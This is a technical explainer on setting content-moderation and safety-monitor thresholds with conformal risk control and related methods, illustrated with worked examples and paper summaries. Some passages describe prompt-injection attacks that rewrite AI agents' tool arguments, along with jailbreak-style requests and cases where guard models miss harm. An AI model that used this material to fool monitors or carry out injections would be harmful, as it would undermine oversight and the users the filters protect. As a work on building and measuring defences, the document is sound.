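For the simple loss, the bound follows from ranking violating items by their catch points, where an item's catch point is the lowest λ at which the system flags it. Allowing 49 misses in 1,000 means setting λ at the 50th-highest catch point. The system then misses a new violating item only if its catch point is higher than λ, which would put it among the top 50 of all 1,001. If the items are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance of a miss is at most 50/1,001.

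For other losses, suppose the operator knew the new item's loss in advance. It could then find the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 items is within the budget. That λ depends only on the collection of items, not on which of them is new. Since each item is equally likely to be the new one, the new item's expected loss equals the average, which is at most α. The operator doesn't actually know the new loss, so the rule substitutes the worst case, B. This can only raise λ, which never increases the loss.

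The worst-case term makes the threshold only slightly more conservative when the calibration set is large. If the items are independent and the scores have no ties, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so with 1,000 items, B = 1 and a 5% budget, it is at least 4.8%.

### Moving ten thresholds with one setting

The rule sets one number, λ, but the system has ten thresholds. The operator therefore has to fix a path, which specifies how all ten fall as λ rises. Angelopoulos and Bates use one shared threshold for every category in their example, which works poorly if the categories' scores are on different scales.

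A path by rank avoids that problem. It uses the p-values from the multiple-testing methods, where p_k(x) is roughly the share of benign items that score at least as high as item x in category k. The system flags category k if p_k(x) ≤ λ, so each category may flag the same share of benign items. A path by severity gives each category a weight w_k, and the system flags category k if p_k(x) ≤ w_k × λ.

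This invented example has nine violating items and a 30% miss budget, which allows two misses because (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 30%. On the severity path, self-harm has a weight of 4, and hate and violence each have a weight of 1. Each item's other p-values are too high to affect the result.

| Item | Category that catches it | Catch point, path by rank | Catch point, path by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
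| A | hate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | hate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| C | violence | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| D | hate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| E | violence | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| F | hate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| G | self-harm | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| H | self-harm | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| I | self-harm | 6.0% | 1.5% |

In both cases λ is the third-highest catch point. On the path by rank, λ is 1.2%, and the system misses H and I, two of the three self-harm items. Each category flags 1.2% of benign items, so over-refusal is at most 3.6%. On the path by severity, λ is 0.9%, and the system misses F and I. It catches two of the three self-harm items, but the self-harm category flags 3.6% of benign items and over-refusal can reach 5.4%.

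The guarantee on the total miss rate is the same for both paths. It holds for any path on which items flagged at one setting stay flagged at every higher setting. The choice of path affects only how many benign items the system blocks and which violating items it misses.

The operator must fix the path without looking at the violating items used to determine λ. It can use benign items to compute the p-values if it collected them independently of the violating ones. But if the operator calibrates ten paths on the same violating items and keeps the one with the fewest over-refusals, the guarantee no longer holds for that path. The operator should compare paths on separate data, then calibrate the chosen one.

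*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers some theory on which path is best when each item has one true category and missing it incurs a fixed loss for that category. It proves that if the classifier's probabilities were exact, multiplying each category's probability by its loss and flagging every category above a cutoff would give the fewest flags for a given expected loss. Real probabilities are estimates, however, and the fewest flags may not mean the fewest blocked items, because one item can receive several flags.

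### Missed items and missed categories

The main example in the 2022 paper uses a different loss, the share of an item's true categories that the system leaves unflagged:

L = 1 − (true categories flagged / all true categories).

If a post is both hateful and violent and the system flags only violence, this loss is 0.5, while the item-missed loss is 0. A third option is to count a loss of 1 whenever any true category goes unflagged. On the four violating items in the earlier six-item table, the average loss is 25% for missed items, 37.5% for the share of categories missed, and 50% for any category missed. (The share differs slightly from that table's label-level miss rate of 40%, because it gives every item equal weight however many categories the item has.)

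Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the share loss on MS COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object. They set a 10% budget, used 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. The method used almost the entire budget on average, but the measured loss must have been somewhat above 10% in many of the splits. On the same photographs, Bates and colleagues found that requiring the flags to include every true label produced larger sets of flags than limiting the share of true labels missed.

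The item-missed loss counts a violating item as caught even if the wrong category flags it. If the fraud category wrongly flags a threat, the share loss still counts the threat as missed, but the item-missed loss does not. The choice of loss can matter a lot even when every violating item belongs to one category. Suppose there are ten categories with independent scores, and violating items score three standard deviations above benign ones in their own category. With a 5% budget for missed items, the correct category misses about 8% of violating items, and false flags from the other nine catch enough of these to meet the budget. The system blocks about 42% of benign items. With a 5% budget for missed categories, false flags don't help, and the system blocks about 60% of benign items.

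The item-missed loss simplifies annotation for an operator who only blocks content, because annotators need to decide only whether an item is violating, not list all its categories.

### Why correlation needs no correction

Conformal risk control needs no correction for dependence between categories because each calibration item contributes only one number. The same is true of the false-label counts of Fisch and colleagues. If errors on hate and violence tend to occur on the same posts, the misses in the calibration data already include those posts.

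Correlation still affects the thresholds. Suppose all the calibration items are both hateful and violent, no other category flags them, and the budget is 5%. If the two categories fail independently, each may miss 22% of the items, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. If they always fail together, each may miss only 5%. With the same three-standard-deviation gap between benign and violating scores, each category wrongly flags 1.3% of benign items in the first case and 8.8% in the second. The operator doesn't need to know which case applies, since the miss count leads to the right λ either way, but correlated failures result in more over-refusals.

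For this to work, the calibration items have to contain the same mix of harms, and of combinations of harms, as live traffic.

A calibration set that the operator sampled by score needs weights. The 2022 paper gives a version of the rule for this, in which each item counts in proportion to its weight and the worst-case term gets the new item's weight w:

(sum of w_i × L_i(λ) + w × B) / (sum of w_i + w) ≤ α.

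The extra term can be large. In the earlier sampling example, 450 of the labelled violating messages had a weight of 20 and one had a weight of 980. A new message from the lightly sampled group would also have a weight of 980. Even if the system missed none of the 451, the left side would be 980/10,960, or 8.9%, so the system couldn't meet a 5% budget without flagging everything. Labelling more of the messages that the classifier scored low would fix this.

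### What an average leaves open

A limit on misses does not limit over-refusal. If a classifier's scores were random noise, conformal risk control would still meet a 5% limit on misses by blocking about 95% of all content. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) gives a less extreme example from medicine. All three versions of a model that marks tumours in images met their targets for missed tumour pixels, but training one of them to account for the risk target cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

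As with any overall miss budget, the system can meet its budget and still miss every item in a rare category. For this reason, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies the method to the tool calls of AI agents, gives each type of field its own threshold and budget.

Two conditions are easy to break. New items must resemble the calibration items, and they stop doing so when traffic changes. The loss must also never rise as the system flags more items, so it can't be the share of flags that are wrong. The 2022 paper proves that the rule can fail badly for such losses, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops a more general theory for them.

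### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

Like the guarantee for conformal p-values, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the error with the operator's own set may be higher. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions whether such a guarantee is relevant to doctors and recommends one that holds for the calibration set actually drawn.

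With 1,000 violating items and 49 allowed misses, the true miss rate is above 5% for about 48% of calibration sets. How far above depends on the number of items:

| Violating items | Misses allowed, average guarantee | True miss rate for 90% of calibration sets | Misses allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 38 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 1 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.3% to 14.6% | none possible |

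The last column uses risk-controlling prediction sets, a method from Bates and colleagues. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate for each λ and picks the smallest λ at and above which the bound stays below the budget. For a yes/no loss, the bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the true miss rate were 5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 38 or fewer misses about 4.4% of the time, and 39 or fewer about 6.0% of the time. The operator can therefore allow up to 38 misses and be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%.

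These are the same binomial calculations that gave a minimum of 59 violating items for a claim of "below 5%". That claim required the operator to choose the threshold rank in advance, but here the operator can safely search along a single path. The true miss rate never increases as λ rises, so the operator can end up over budget only if the confidence bound fails at the point where the true rate crosses 5%. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many settings the operator tries. The proof requires the items to be independent draws from the same traffic, a slightly stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal risk control requires.

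Guaranteeing the limit with 95% confidence, rather than on average, requires a lower threshold, so the system blocks more benign items. The operator can allow 38 misses instead of 49, which lowers the average miss rate from 5.0% to 3.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that this extra strictness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of violating items. With 10,000 violating items, the operator could allow 463 misses, compared with 499 under the average guarantee.

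Losses with values between 0 and 1, such as the share of categories missed, need a different confidence bound. Bates and colleagues recommend one that tightens when the losses vary little. As a rough guide, they suggest about 1,000 calibration items for a 10% budget, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. For rare harms, most operators cannot collect enough items for the 1% and 0.1% budgets.

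The average guarantee may be enough if the operator will recalibrate often on fresh data, since error rates above and below the budget will tend to even out. The high-probability version is worth its extra over-refusals for thresholds that will stay in place for a year, or for a category where exceeding the budget would be serious.

### Tests on guard models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two guarantees on scores from safety classifiers. It sets a budget for false alarms instead of misses, so it applies the same rule to benign items with the direction of λ reversed. The monitor checks a conversation after every turn and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. The loss is 1 if any turn of a safe conversation triggers an alarm. This is the any-flag rule applied to turns instead of categories, and the method again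 needs no model of how the turns' scores depend on each other.

Both versions kept false alarms within budget on two sets of harmful and harmless exchanges. With a small classifier trained to spot harm in partial responses, they caught nearly all the harm, but with Llama Guard they caught less than 80% in conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues instead set a budget for misses, which were undetected wrong answers. The monitor stayed within that budget, but it raised many false alarms when the budget was strict.

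*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the high-probability approach to a system that rewrites unsafe text while a chatbot is producing it. The system splits the response into claims at markers such as full stops and new lines, and a guard model scores the response after each claim. If the "safe" score doesn't exceed the highest unsafe category's score by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and generates another. If it gets stuck, it adds random noise to the chatbot's internal state to produce more varied text.

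The margin plays the role of λ. Kang and colleagues use calibration prompts to compute an upper bound on the average risk of each configuration. They apply a Bonferroni correction across all the configurations they test, so with high probability every configuration they certify has an average risk within the limit. Their bound also works for losses between 0 and 1, which makes it looser than the binomial bound for yes/no losses. In the example with 1,000 violating items, it would allow 35 misses instead of 38.

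The tests used two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to get past the chatbot's safety training. The measured risk stayed below the 10% limit in every setting, and larger margins reduced it further. A response took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the system stored its work on claims it had already approved. Generating ten responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

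The "risk" in these results is the probability of harm according to a guard model, not the share of responses that people would judge harmful. The system keeps rewriting a response until the guard scores it as safe, so when the same guard also measures the result, the figure is low partly because of the method itself. A coded insult that the guard scores as safe would pass the filter and count as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality. An operator could fix this by having people label the calibration responses and computing the loss from those labels. The tests also used only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the system would delete harmless claims from ordinary answers.

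## Several error budgets and several thresholds at once

A system that meets a 5% miss budget may still block 42% of benign items, as one earlier example did, and a system that meets a 1% over-refusal budget may miss most harmful items. Most operators therefore need at least two budgets, one for misses and one for over-refusals, and often a separate miss budget for each category. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases over-refusals, so meeting one budget makes the other harder to meet.

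The share of flags that are wrong doesn't rise or fall steadily as the threshold drops. Suppose the six highest-scoring items in the threats category are, in order, one benign item, three threats and two benign items. As the threshold drops past each item, the wrong share goes from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 40% and 50%. Only the fourth threshold meets a 30% budget, so an operator who raised or lowered it out of caution would exceed the budget.

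Ten thresholds with 20 possible values each also give the operator 20^10 combinations to search, or about ten trillion. A computer that checked a million per second would need about four months. Even then, the best combination's result on the calibration set would be partly due to luck.

### A separate budget for each category

The simplest way to protect every category is to run conformal risk control once per category, using only that category's violating items. If category k has n_k such items and an error budget of α_k, its threshold may miss at most α_k(n_k + 1) − 1 of them, rounded down. This allows two misses in a critical category with 299 items and a 1% budget, and eleven in a less serious one with 99 items and a 12% budget.

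The ten guarantees need no correction for the number of categories, because each one concerns the average miss rate in its own category and holds whatever happens in the others. But an operator who wants 95% confidence that all ten true miss rates are within budget needs a correction, such as Bonferroni's.

Correlation between categories does not affect these separate guarantees, but it does affect the combined result. If every category misses 5% of its items, the system's overall miss rate can be as high as 5% times the average number of categories per violating item, or 6.75% with 1.35 categories per item. The rate gets this high only if every miss falls on an item with a single true category and no other flag catches it. The operator has to measure over-refusal separately.

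*Beyond Aggregate Risk* measured what can happen when a system has only one overall error budget. It studied the arguments that AI agents fill in when they use tools, such as an email's recipient or the account for a payment, but the same arithmetic applies to harm categories. In the attacks it studied, hidden text in a web page or email changes an argument against the user's wishes, and a violation occurs when the system lets the changed argument through. If one type of argument makes up a share p of the total, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that type. "Target" arguments, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit could allow about 8% of them to be violations.

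On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, a system with a 10% overall error budget had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target argument. Giving each type of argument its own threshold fixed this. With a 1% limit on target arguments, separate thresholds kept violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models, while each of four single-threshold methods exceeded the limit on at least one model. But the agents' utility score was only 9.4% to 14.9% with separate thresholds, and some of the single-threshold methods reached more than 30%. The test also used a detection score computed from the attacker's own text, so an ordinary detector would probably do worse.

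Separate budgets require enough examples of each type. Credentials, such as passwords, appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the smallest budget they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The paper's method pools such rare types and sets one threshold for the pool, so the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole. If a moderation team pools 9 examples of self-harm instructions with 90 threats, a 5% budget allows four misses, and all four could be self-harm instructions.

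Correlation between items is a more serious problem here than correlation between categories. Several arguments from one attack tend to fail together, as do fifty near-copies of a post from one campaign. Counting them as independent examples makes the calibration set look larger than it is.

### Several miss budgets on one path

Some budgets, such as a limit on violating items missed entirely, depend on all ten thresholds together. An operator can combine several such budgets by moving all the thresholds along one path, as in basic conformal risk control, where a higher λ means more flags. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) states the rule for this case, which is to compute λ separately for each budget and use the most cautious result.

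Suppose the overall miss budget requires λ = 1.2%, a budget for missed threats requires 2.0%, and a budget for the share of categories missed requires 0.9%. The operator sets λ to 2.0%, the largest of the three. Each loss is then no higher than it would be at the λ its own budget requires, so all three budgets hold on average. The same argument works for any number of budgets. It assumes that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, that each loss is bounded and never rises with λ, and that the most cautious setting always meets every budget. Over-refusal rises with λ, so it can't be one of the budgets.

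The rule can block many more benign items than separate thresholds would if one category is much harder to classify than the rest. On a path where λ is the share of benign items that each category may flag, suppose self-harm needs λ = 6% and the other nine categories need 1%. The system could then block up to 60% of benign items with a shared λ of 6%, compared with at most 15% with separate thresholds.

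Taking the most cautious of many estimates also adds caution by chance alone. If ten categories have identical true miss rates along the path, a 5% budget each, and 100 separate calibration items each, the most cautious of the ten results will typically bring the true miss rate down to about 2%. If the same items carried several of the labels, the chance errors would be correlated and the result would be closer to 5%. Correlation between the risks reduces the excess caution, but the guarantee holds with or without it.

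Bai and Ramdas also found a way to use the error budget that conformal risk control leaves unused. For every possible new item, their method calculates how much of the budget would be left over and relaxes λ accordingly. In image labelling with 50 calibration images and a 15% error limit, it raised the average error from 14.2% to 15.0% and cut the average number of possible labels per prediction from 10.8 to 8.9. The gain would probably be small with 1,000 calibration items, because conformal risk control then leaves little of the budget unused.

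### Learn then Test

To limit misses and over-refusals together, the operator needs a method that works for losses moving in any direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of thresholds as a series of hypothesis tests. In moderation, the steps would be:

1. List the candidate settings. Each setting is a complete list of ten thresholds.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the budget.
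3. Compute a p-value from the calibration items. For a yes/no loss, this is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the budget.
4. Apply a family-wise correction across the settings, and certify those whose null hypothesis is rejected.
5. Choose any certified setting.

The correction in step 4 depends on the number of settings tested, not the number of harm categories, so testing 100 settings requires the same correction whether the classifier has one category or ten. Max-rank and the other multiple-testing methods for single items instead correct for the number of categories, because they treat the categories on one item as the family of tests.

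With an allowed error probability of 5%, there is a 95% chance that every certified setting is truly within budget. The operator can therefore pick the certified setting with the fewest over-refusals, even when counting them on the same calibration items. If the method certifies no setting, either the classifier is too weak for the budgets or the calibration set is too small.

When there are several error budgets, a setting's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual budgets. If a setting exceeds any budget, its p-value for that budget is rarely small, and the largest p-value is at least as big. Adding budgets therefore requires no extra correction.

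Having several error budgets makes certification harder, and how much harder depends on how correlated the test results are. Suppose a setting has an 80% chance of passing the test for each of ten category budgets. It passes all ten only 11% of the time if the results are independent, but 80% of the time if they always agree. As with conformal risk control, the guarantee itself needs no correction for correlation between categories.

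Giving each category its own miss-rate budget prevents an overall average from hiding a failing category, provided that each category has enough examples. Certifying a category's miss rate below 5% requires 149 violating items with no misses when there are 100 settings and a Bonferroni correction, compared with 59 for a single setting fixed in advance.

### Limiting wrong flags with Learn then Test

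Learn then Test can limit the share of wrong flags because it doesn't require the loss to consistently rise or fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on MS COCO photographs, trying 1,001 values of one shared threshold and calibrating on 4,000 photographs. They required 90% confidence that, on average, at most 20% of a photograph's predicted labels were wrong. In a second version with a 50% limit, a Bonferroni correction gave a median of five labels per photograph, and the best alternative correction gave six. Correcting for a thousand thresholds therefore lost few labels with a calibration set of this size.

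Another of the paper's examples is more useful for moderation, where item-by-item averages can hide a large share of wrong blocks. It limits the error rate among only the items on which the classifier makes a prediction, which in moderation corresponds to the share of blocked messages that are benign. Suppose a setting blocks 500 messages in a random sample of traffic. If the operator tests no other settings and finds at most 38 benign messages among the 500, it can certify with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the setting's blocks are wrong. Annotators have to check only the blocked messages, but the result depends on how common harm was when the operator drew the sample.

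### Choosing which settings to test

A Bonferroni correction treats 100 settings as 100 separate chances of error. In practice, neighbouring settings make nearly the same mistakes, so their p-values are strongly correlated and much of the correction is unnecessary. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the need for this correction. The operator orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The method certifies an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

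With a single miss budget, the natural order runs from the lowest thresholds to the highest. With an over-refusal budget as well, that sequence would fail at once, because the lowest thresholds block too many benign items. The acceptable settings lie somewhere in the middle. One solution is to start at several points and divide the 5% among them. Here is what each choice would allow with a 5% miss budget and a 1% over-refusal budget:

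| Correction | p-value needed | Misses allowed in 1,000 violating items | Wrong blocks allowed in 10,000 benign items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, one starting point | 0.05 | 38 | 83 |
| Fixed sequence, 20 starting points | 0.0025 | 31 | 72 |
| Bonferroni, 100 settings | 0.0005 | 28 | 68 |
| Bonferroni, all 20^10 settings | 5 × 10^−15 | 6 | 32 |

The allowed counts shrink slowly as the number of settings grows, so the last row is more achievable than it may look. But very few classifiers have a setting that misses only 6 items in 1,000 and wrongly blocks only 32 in 10,000, and the operator would need months to look for it.

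A better approach uses one part of the labelled data to find promising settings and another to test them. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an object detector with three thresholds and three error limits. Their grid of 50 × 5 × 25 values gave 6,250 settings. They used the first part of the data to learn a good order for testing the settings, then ran fixed-sequence testing on the second. They also describe a more general scheme, in which each certified setting passes its share of the allowed error probability to its neighbours.

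*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* combines such a search with the tests. Its first stage looks for settings on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on another. If setting A misses 4% of harm and blocks 0.9% of benign items, and setting B misses 4.5% and blocks 1.2%, B is not worth testing. The second stage tests the remaining candidates against the budgets. With ten thresholds and only two budgets, most of the 20^10 settings are probably worse than some other setting on both measures, so the first stage can greatly reduce the number of settings to test. The reduction is smaller with more budgets, because fewer settings are then worse than another on every measure. It is larger when the errors in different budgets rise and fall together, because there are fewer trade-offs and the frontier is smaller.

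### MultiRisk

Learn then Test makes no use of any special structure in the problem. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, look at systems that apply several filters in a fixed order of priority. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold decides what happens to the item, and the later filters play no part. Each filter j has a budget β_j for the average cost of its firing:

E[V_j × 1{S_1 ≤ λ_1, …, S_(j−1) ≤ λ_(j−1), S_j > λ_j}] ≤ β_j,

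where S_j is the filter's score, λ_j its threshold and V_j the cost when it fires. The number in braces is 1 if all the earlier filters let the item pass and filter j stops it, and 0 otherwise.

These budgets limit the downsides of intervening but not the number of misses. A filter whose threshold is so high that it never intervenes always meets its budget, however much harm gets through. The method sets the thresholds as low as the budgets allow, so that few responses pass unchanged.

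The order lets the operator set the thresholds one at a time, without searching a grid. Suppose the invented service turns its three severity tiers into three filters, with budgets of 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.3% of benign messages, and has 9,999 benign calibration items. Each wrong block counts as a loss of 1. The critical threshold may block up to 29 benign items, since (29 + 1)/10,000 is 0.3%. The serious threshold may block up to 39 of those that remain, and the lesser threshold up to 29 of the rest. Together, the three filters then block at most 1% of benign messages on average.

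Bonferroni thresholds with the same shares would also stay within 1%, but they leave some of the budget unused when false flags overlap. Here an item counts only against the first filter that stops it. If 20 of the 29 items stopped by the critical filter also have the highest scores in the serious tier, they use none of the serious tier's budget, so its threshold can drop until 59 benign items score above it instead of 39. The serious filter then catches more threats. Correlation between the filters' false flags therefore lowers the later thresholds automatically. The order of the filters matters because only the later ones benefit.

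When costs vary between messages, the calculation needs more care because the second threshold depends on the first, which depends on the calibration data. This breaks the symmetry between calibration items and new ones. MultiRisk handles the problem by computing slightly higher versions of the earlier thresholds from slightly smaller budgets and using them to set each later threshold. It guarantees that each filter's average cost stays within budget if the items are exchangeable, the costs are bounded and the highest available thresholds always meet the budgets. Like basic conformal risk control, it does not guarantee this for any particular calibration set.

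Joshi and colleagues compared this with MultiRisk-Base, a simpler version without the correction. In a simulation with only 20 calibration items, one filter's cost was usually below 1 but 90 in one case out of a hundred. With a budget of 0.23, the simple version's average cost was 0.67. The full version's average cost was zero, because it set the threshold so high that the filter never fired. With hundreds of calibration items and costs of similar size, the two versions perform almost the same.

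Their main experiment used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, with 500 items for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged results over ten random splits. The first filter averaged Llama Guard 3's probabilities for violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. The second did the same for non-violent crimes, defamation and privacy, and the third measured how uncertain the chatbot was about its own answer. When a filter flagged an answer, the system replaced it with a short refusal, and a separate model rated how unhelpful that refusal was. The three error budgets for this rating started at 10% of its largest value, and they raised each in turn to as much as 50%.

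MultiRisk kept all three costs close to their budgets, and the answers it let through had a lower total cost in unhelpfulness than under any of three versions of Learn then Test. However, the comparison favours MultiRisk. Learn then Test guarantees its budgets with high probability, and MultiRisk only on average, so Joshi and colleagues gave Learn then Test smaller budgets to make up for the difference. By their formula, a 10% budget becomes

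(10% − 5%) / (1 − 5%) = 5.3%

when the allowed error probability is 5%. They also used a Bonferroni correction, although fixed-sequence testing usually does better. The experiment supports MultiRisk for operators who want average guarantees and have a clear order of priority. It doesn't show how much harm either method let through, since neither the budgets nor the final comparison counted harmful answers.

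### Losses that rise and fall

Learn then Test can handle a loss that rises and falls as the threshold changes, such as the share of flags that are wrong, but its guarantee must hold with high probability. Two papers from 2026 examine how far ordinary conformal risk control can exceed the error limit with such a loss when the operator wants only an average guarantee.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will appear to meet the error budget by luck. Suppose the budget for wrong flags is 10%, and 100 candidate thresholds all have a true wrong-flag rate of 12%. With 1,000 calibration items, each threshold has about a 2% chance of appearing to meet the budget. If the thresholds' errors were independent, there would be an almost 90% chance that at least one would appear to meet it, and the method would choose that threshold. In practice, thresholds that are close together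 have strongly correlated errors, so the chance is lower.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, put a limit on the damage. For m candidate settings, n calibration items and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the budget by at most

D = √(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 items, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. To guarantee a 5% budget with 10,000 items, the operator would tune to 3.2%. With 1,000 items, D is larger than the budget, so the method can't guarantee 5%. The number of settings matters much less than the number of items. With 10,000 items, going from 100 settings to all 20^10 raises D only from 1.8 to 4.0 points.

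The formula assumes that items are independent draws from the same traffic and that the last setting on the list truly meets the budget. Aldirawi and colleagues also proved that an excess of roughly this size is unavoidable for some distributions if the operator keeps the ordinary selection rule. The formula ignores correlation between settings, so it is probably too cautious for thresholds that are close together.

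*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* uses stability instead. If leaving one item out of the calibration set barely changes the loss at the chosen setting, the expected loss can exceed the budget only slightly. For losses that never rise with λ, the excess is zero, so the usual guarantee holds. For a loss that changes smoothly and crosses the budget cleanly in one place, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than D. The guarantee is weaker for a loss that stays near the budget over a wide range of thresholds, because one item can then move the chosen threshold far.

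The paper applies this to error rates among items on which a classifier makes a prediction. The excess depends on how many places the threshold moves in the score ranking when one item is left out. With a 10% limit, 10,000 items and an average shift of five places, the bound on the excess is 0.09 percentage points, measured over all items. That is negligible if the classifier makes a prediction on most of them. For a moderation system that flags 2% of traffic, the bound must be divided by 0.02, so the share of flags that are wrong could exceed the limit by up to 4.5 percentage points.

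## Choosing a method, with all of them applied to one example

The methods are easiest to compare on a single classifier, so we return to the invented service, which has a million messages a day, 10,000 of them violating, and ten categories. We assume that benign scores in every category follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each violating message belongs to one category, where its score follows the same distribution shifted to a mean of 4, and the harm is divided evenly among the categories. As in the earlier model, false flags overlap through one common trigger, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.8. The calibration set is large enough that sampling error hardly matters.

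| Rule for setting the thresholds | Caught, correlation 0 | Caught, 0.5 | Caught, 0.8 | Over-refusal, correlation 0 | Over-refusal, 0.5 | Over-refusal, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of benign messages per category, no correction | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bonferroni, 0.1% per category | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 1.0% | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| Cutoff fitted to the joint flags, 1% over-refusal | 81.9% | 86.3% | 90.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
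| 5% miss budget | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 8.9% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| At most 10% of blocks wrong | 56.7% | 63.6% | 71.0% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

"Caught" counts only flags from the message's own category. Stray flags from the other nine would add less than half a percentage point.

Most of the differences between rows come from the budgets, not the statistics. The 5% miss budget at correlation 0 gives 9,500 correct blocks a day and about 88,000 wrong ones, while the limit on wrong blocks gives about 5,700 correct and 630 wrong, so neither is better on both counts.

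Only the Bonferroni row and the row below it have the same target, and choosing between their methods can change how many violating messages are caught. A cutoff fitted to the joint flags lets each category flag 0.10%, 0.18% or 0.36% of benign messages, depending on the correlation. It catches about 860 more violating messages a day than Bonferroni when the correlation is 0.8, but no more when the correlation is 0.

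Unlike Bonferroni thresholds, the fitted cutoff can also let over-refusal exceed 1% if the correlation falls. If an operator fits it when the correlation is 0.8 and the correlation then disappears, perhaps because a new version of the classifier no longer reacts to swearing, over-refusal rises from 1% to 3.5% even though no single category has become worse.

### Pairs of budgets that no threshold can meet

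An operator might reasonably want at most 5% misses and at most 1% over-refusal. This classifier can't meet both limits at any of the three correlations. Conformal risk control would meet the miss limit but exceed the over-refusal limit, max-rank would do the reverse, and Learn then Test would almost certainly certify no setting.

Uneven thresholds don't help either. Suppose the correlation is 0 and one category gets half of the 1% over-refusal budget, while the other nine share the rest. The classifier then catches 92% of violations in the favoured category, but the rate in the others falls to 77%, and the average drops from 82% to 79%. Each increase in a category's share of the budget raises its catch rate by less than the one before, so an even split is best when categories are equally common and equally difficult. If nearly all the harm were in one category, an uneven split could do better,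 and a classifier with only that category would barely meet both budgets.

An operator can check whether a pair of budgets is feasible on real data by setting the thresholds to meet the miss budget, applying them all to the benign calibration items and counting the blocks. If the total is far over the budget for benign blocks, other methods are probably not worth trying, though uneven thresholds may be if some categories are much easier than others.

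One option is a better classifier. The gap between benign and violating scores would have to grow from 4 standard deviations to about 4.7 at correlation 0, or 4.3 at 0.8. Retraining can produce large gains. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, it raised one guard's catch rate on a difficult set of requests from 24% to 89% at the same 1% false-positive rate, although false flags on harmless prompts with violent words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding a second monitor was less useful. When the combined false-positive rate of each pair was held to 1%, pairs that flagged a request if either monitor flagged it did no better than the best single monitor.

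Another option is to change the budgets. Allowing 10% misses instead of 5% lowers over-refusal to 3.2% at a correlation of 0 and to 0.9% at 0.8, so the looser pair of budgets can be met only if the false flags overlap heavily.

### A review band between two thresholds

The operator can also keep both budgets by giving each category two thresholds and having reviewers decide the messages that score between them. The system automatically blocks messages that score above the upper threshold and allows those that score below the lower one. In this example, the 1% over-refusal budget sets the upper thresholds and the 5% miss budget sets the lower ones. If reviewers make no mistakes, the system meets both budgets.

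The band's load is the number of benign messages plus the number of violating messages that fall in it. The benign share is the difference between the two over-refusal rates. At correlation 0, that is 8.88% − 1% = 7.88% of 990,000 benign messages, or 78,012.

| Correlation | Benign messages in the band a day | Violating messages in the band a day | Eight-hour review shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78,000 | 1,300 | 53 |
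| 0.5 | 39,600 | 870 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 15,600 | 450 | 11 |

The last column assumes 1,500 items per shift, the usual target for the moderators in India whom Tania Chatterjee interviewed, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves 15 to 20 seconds per item. Chatterjee found that moderators under this pressure took the quick cases first and left the complex ones waiting, which suggests that a queue made up entirely of borderline cases may be hard to review at this rate.

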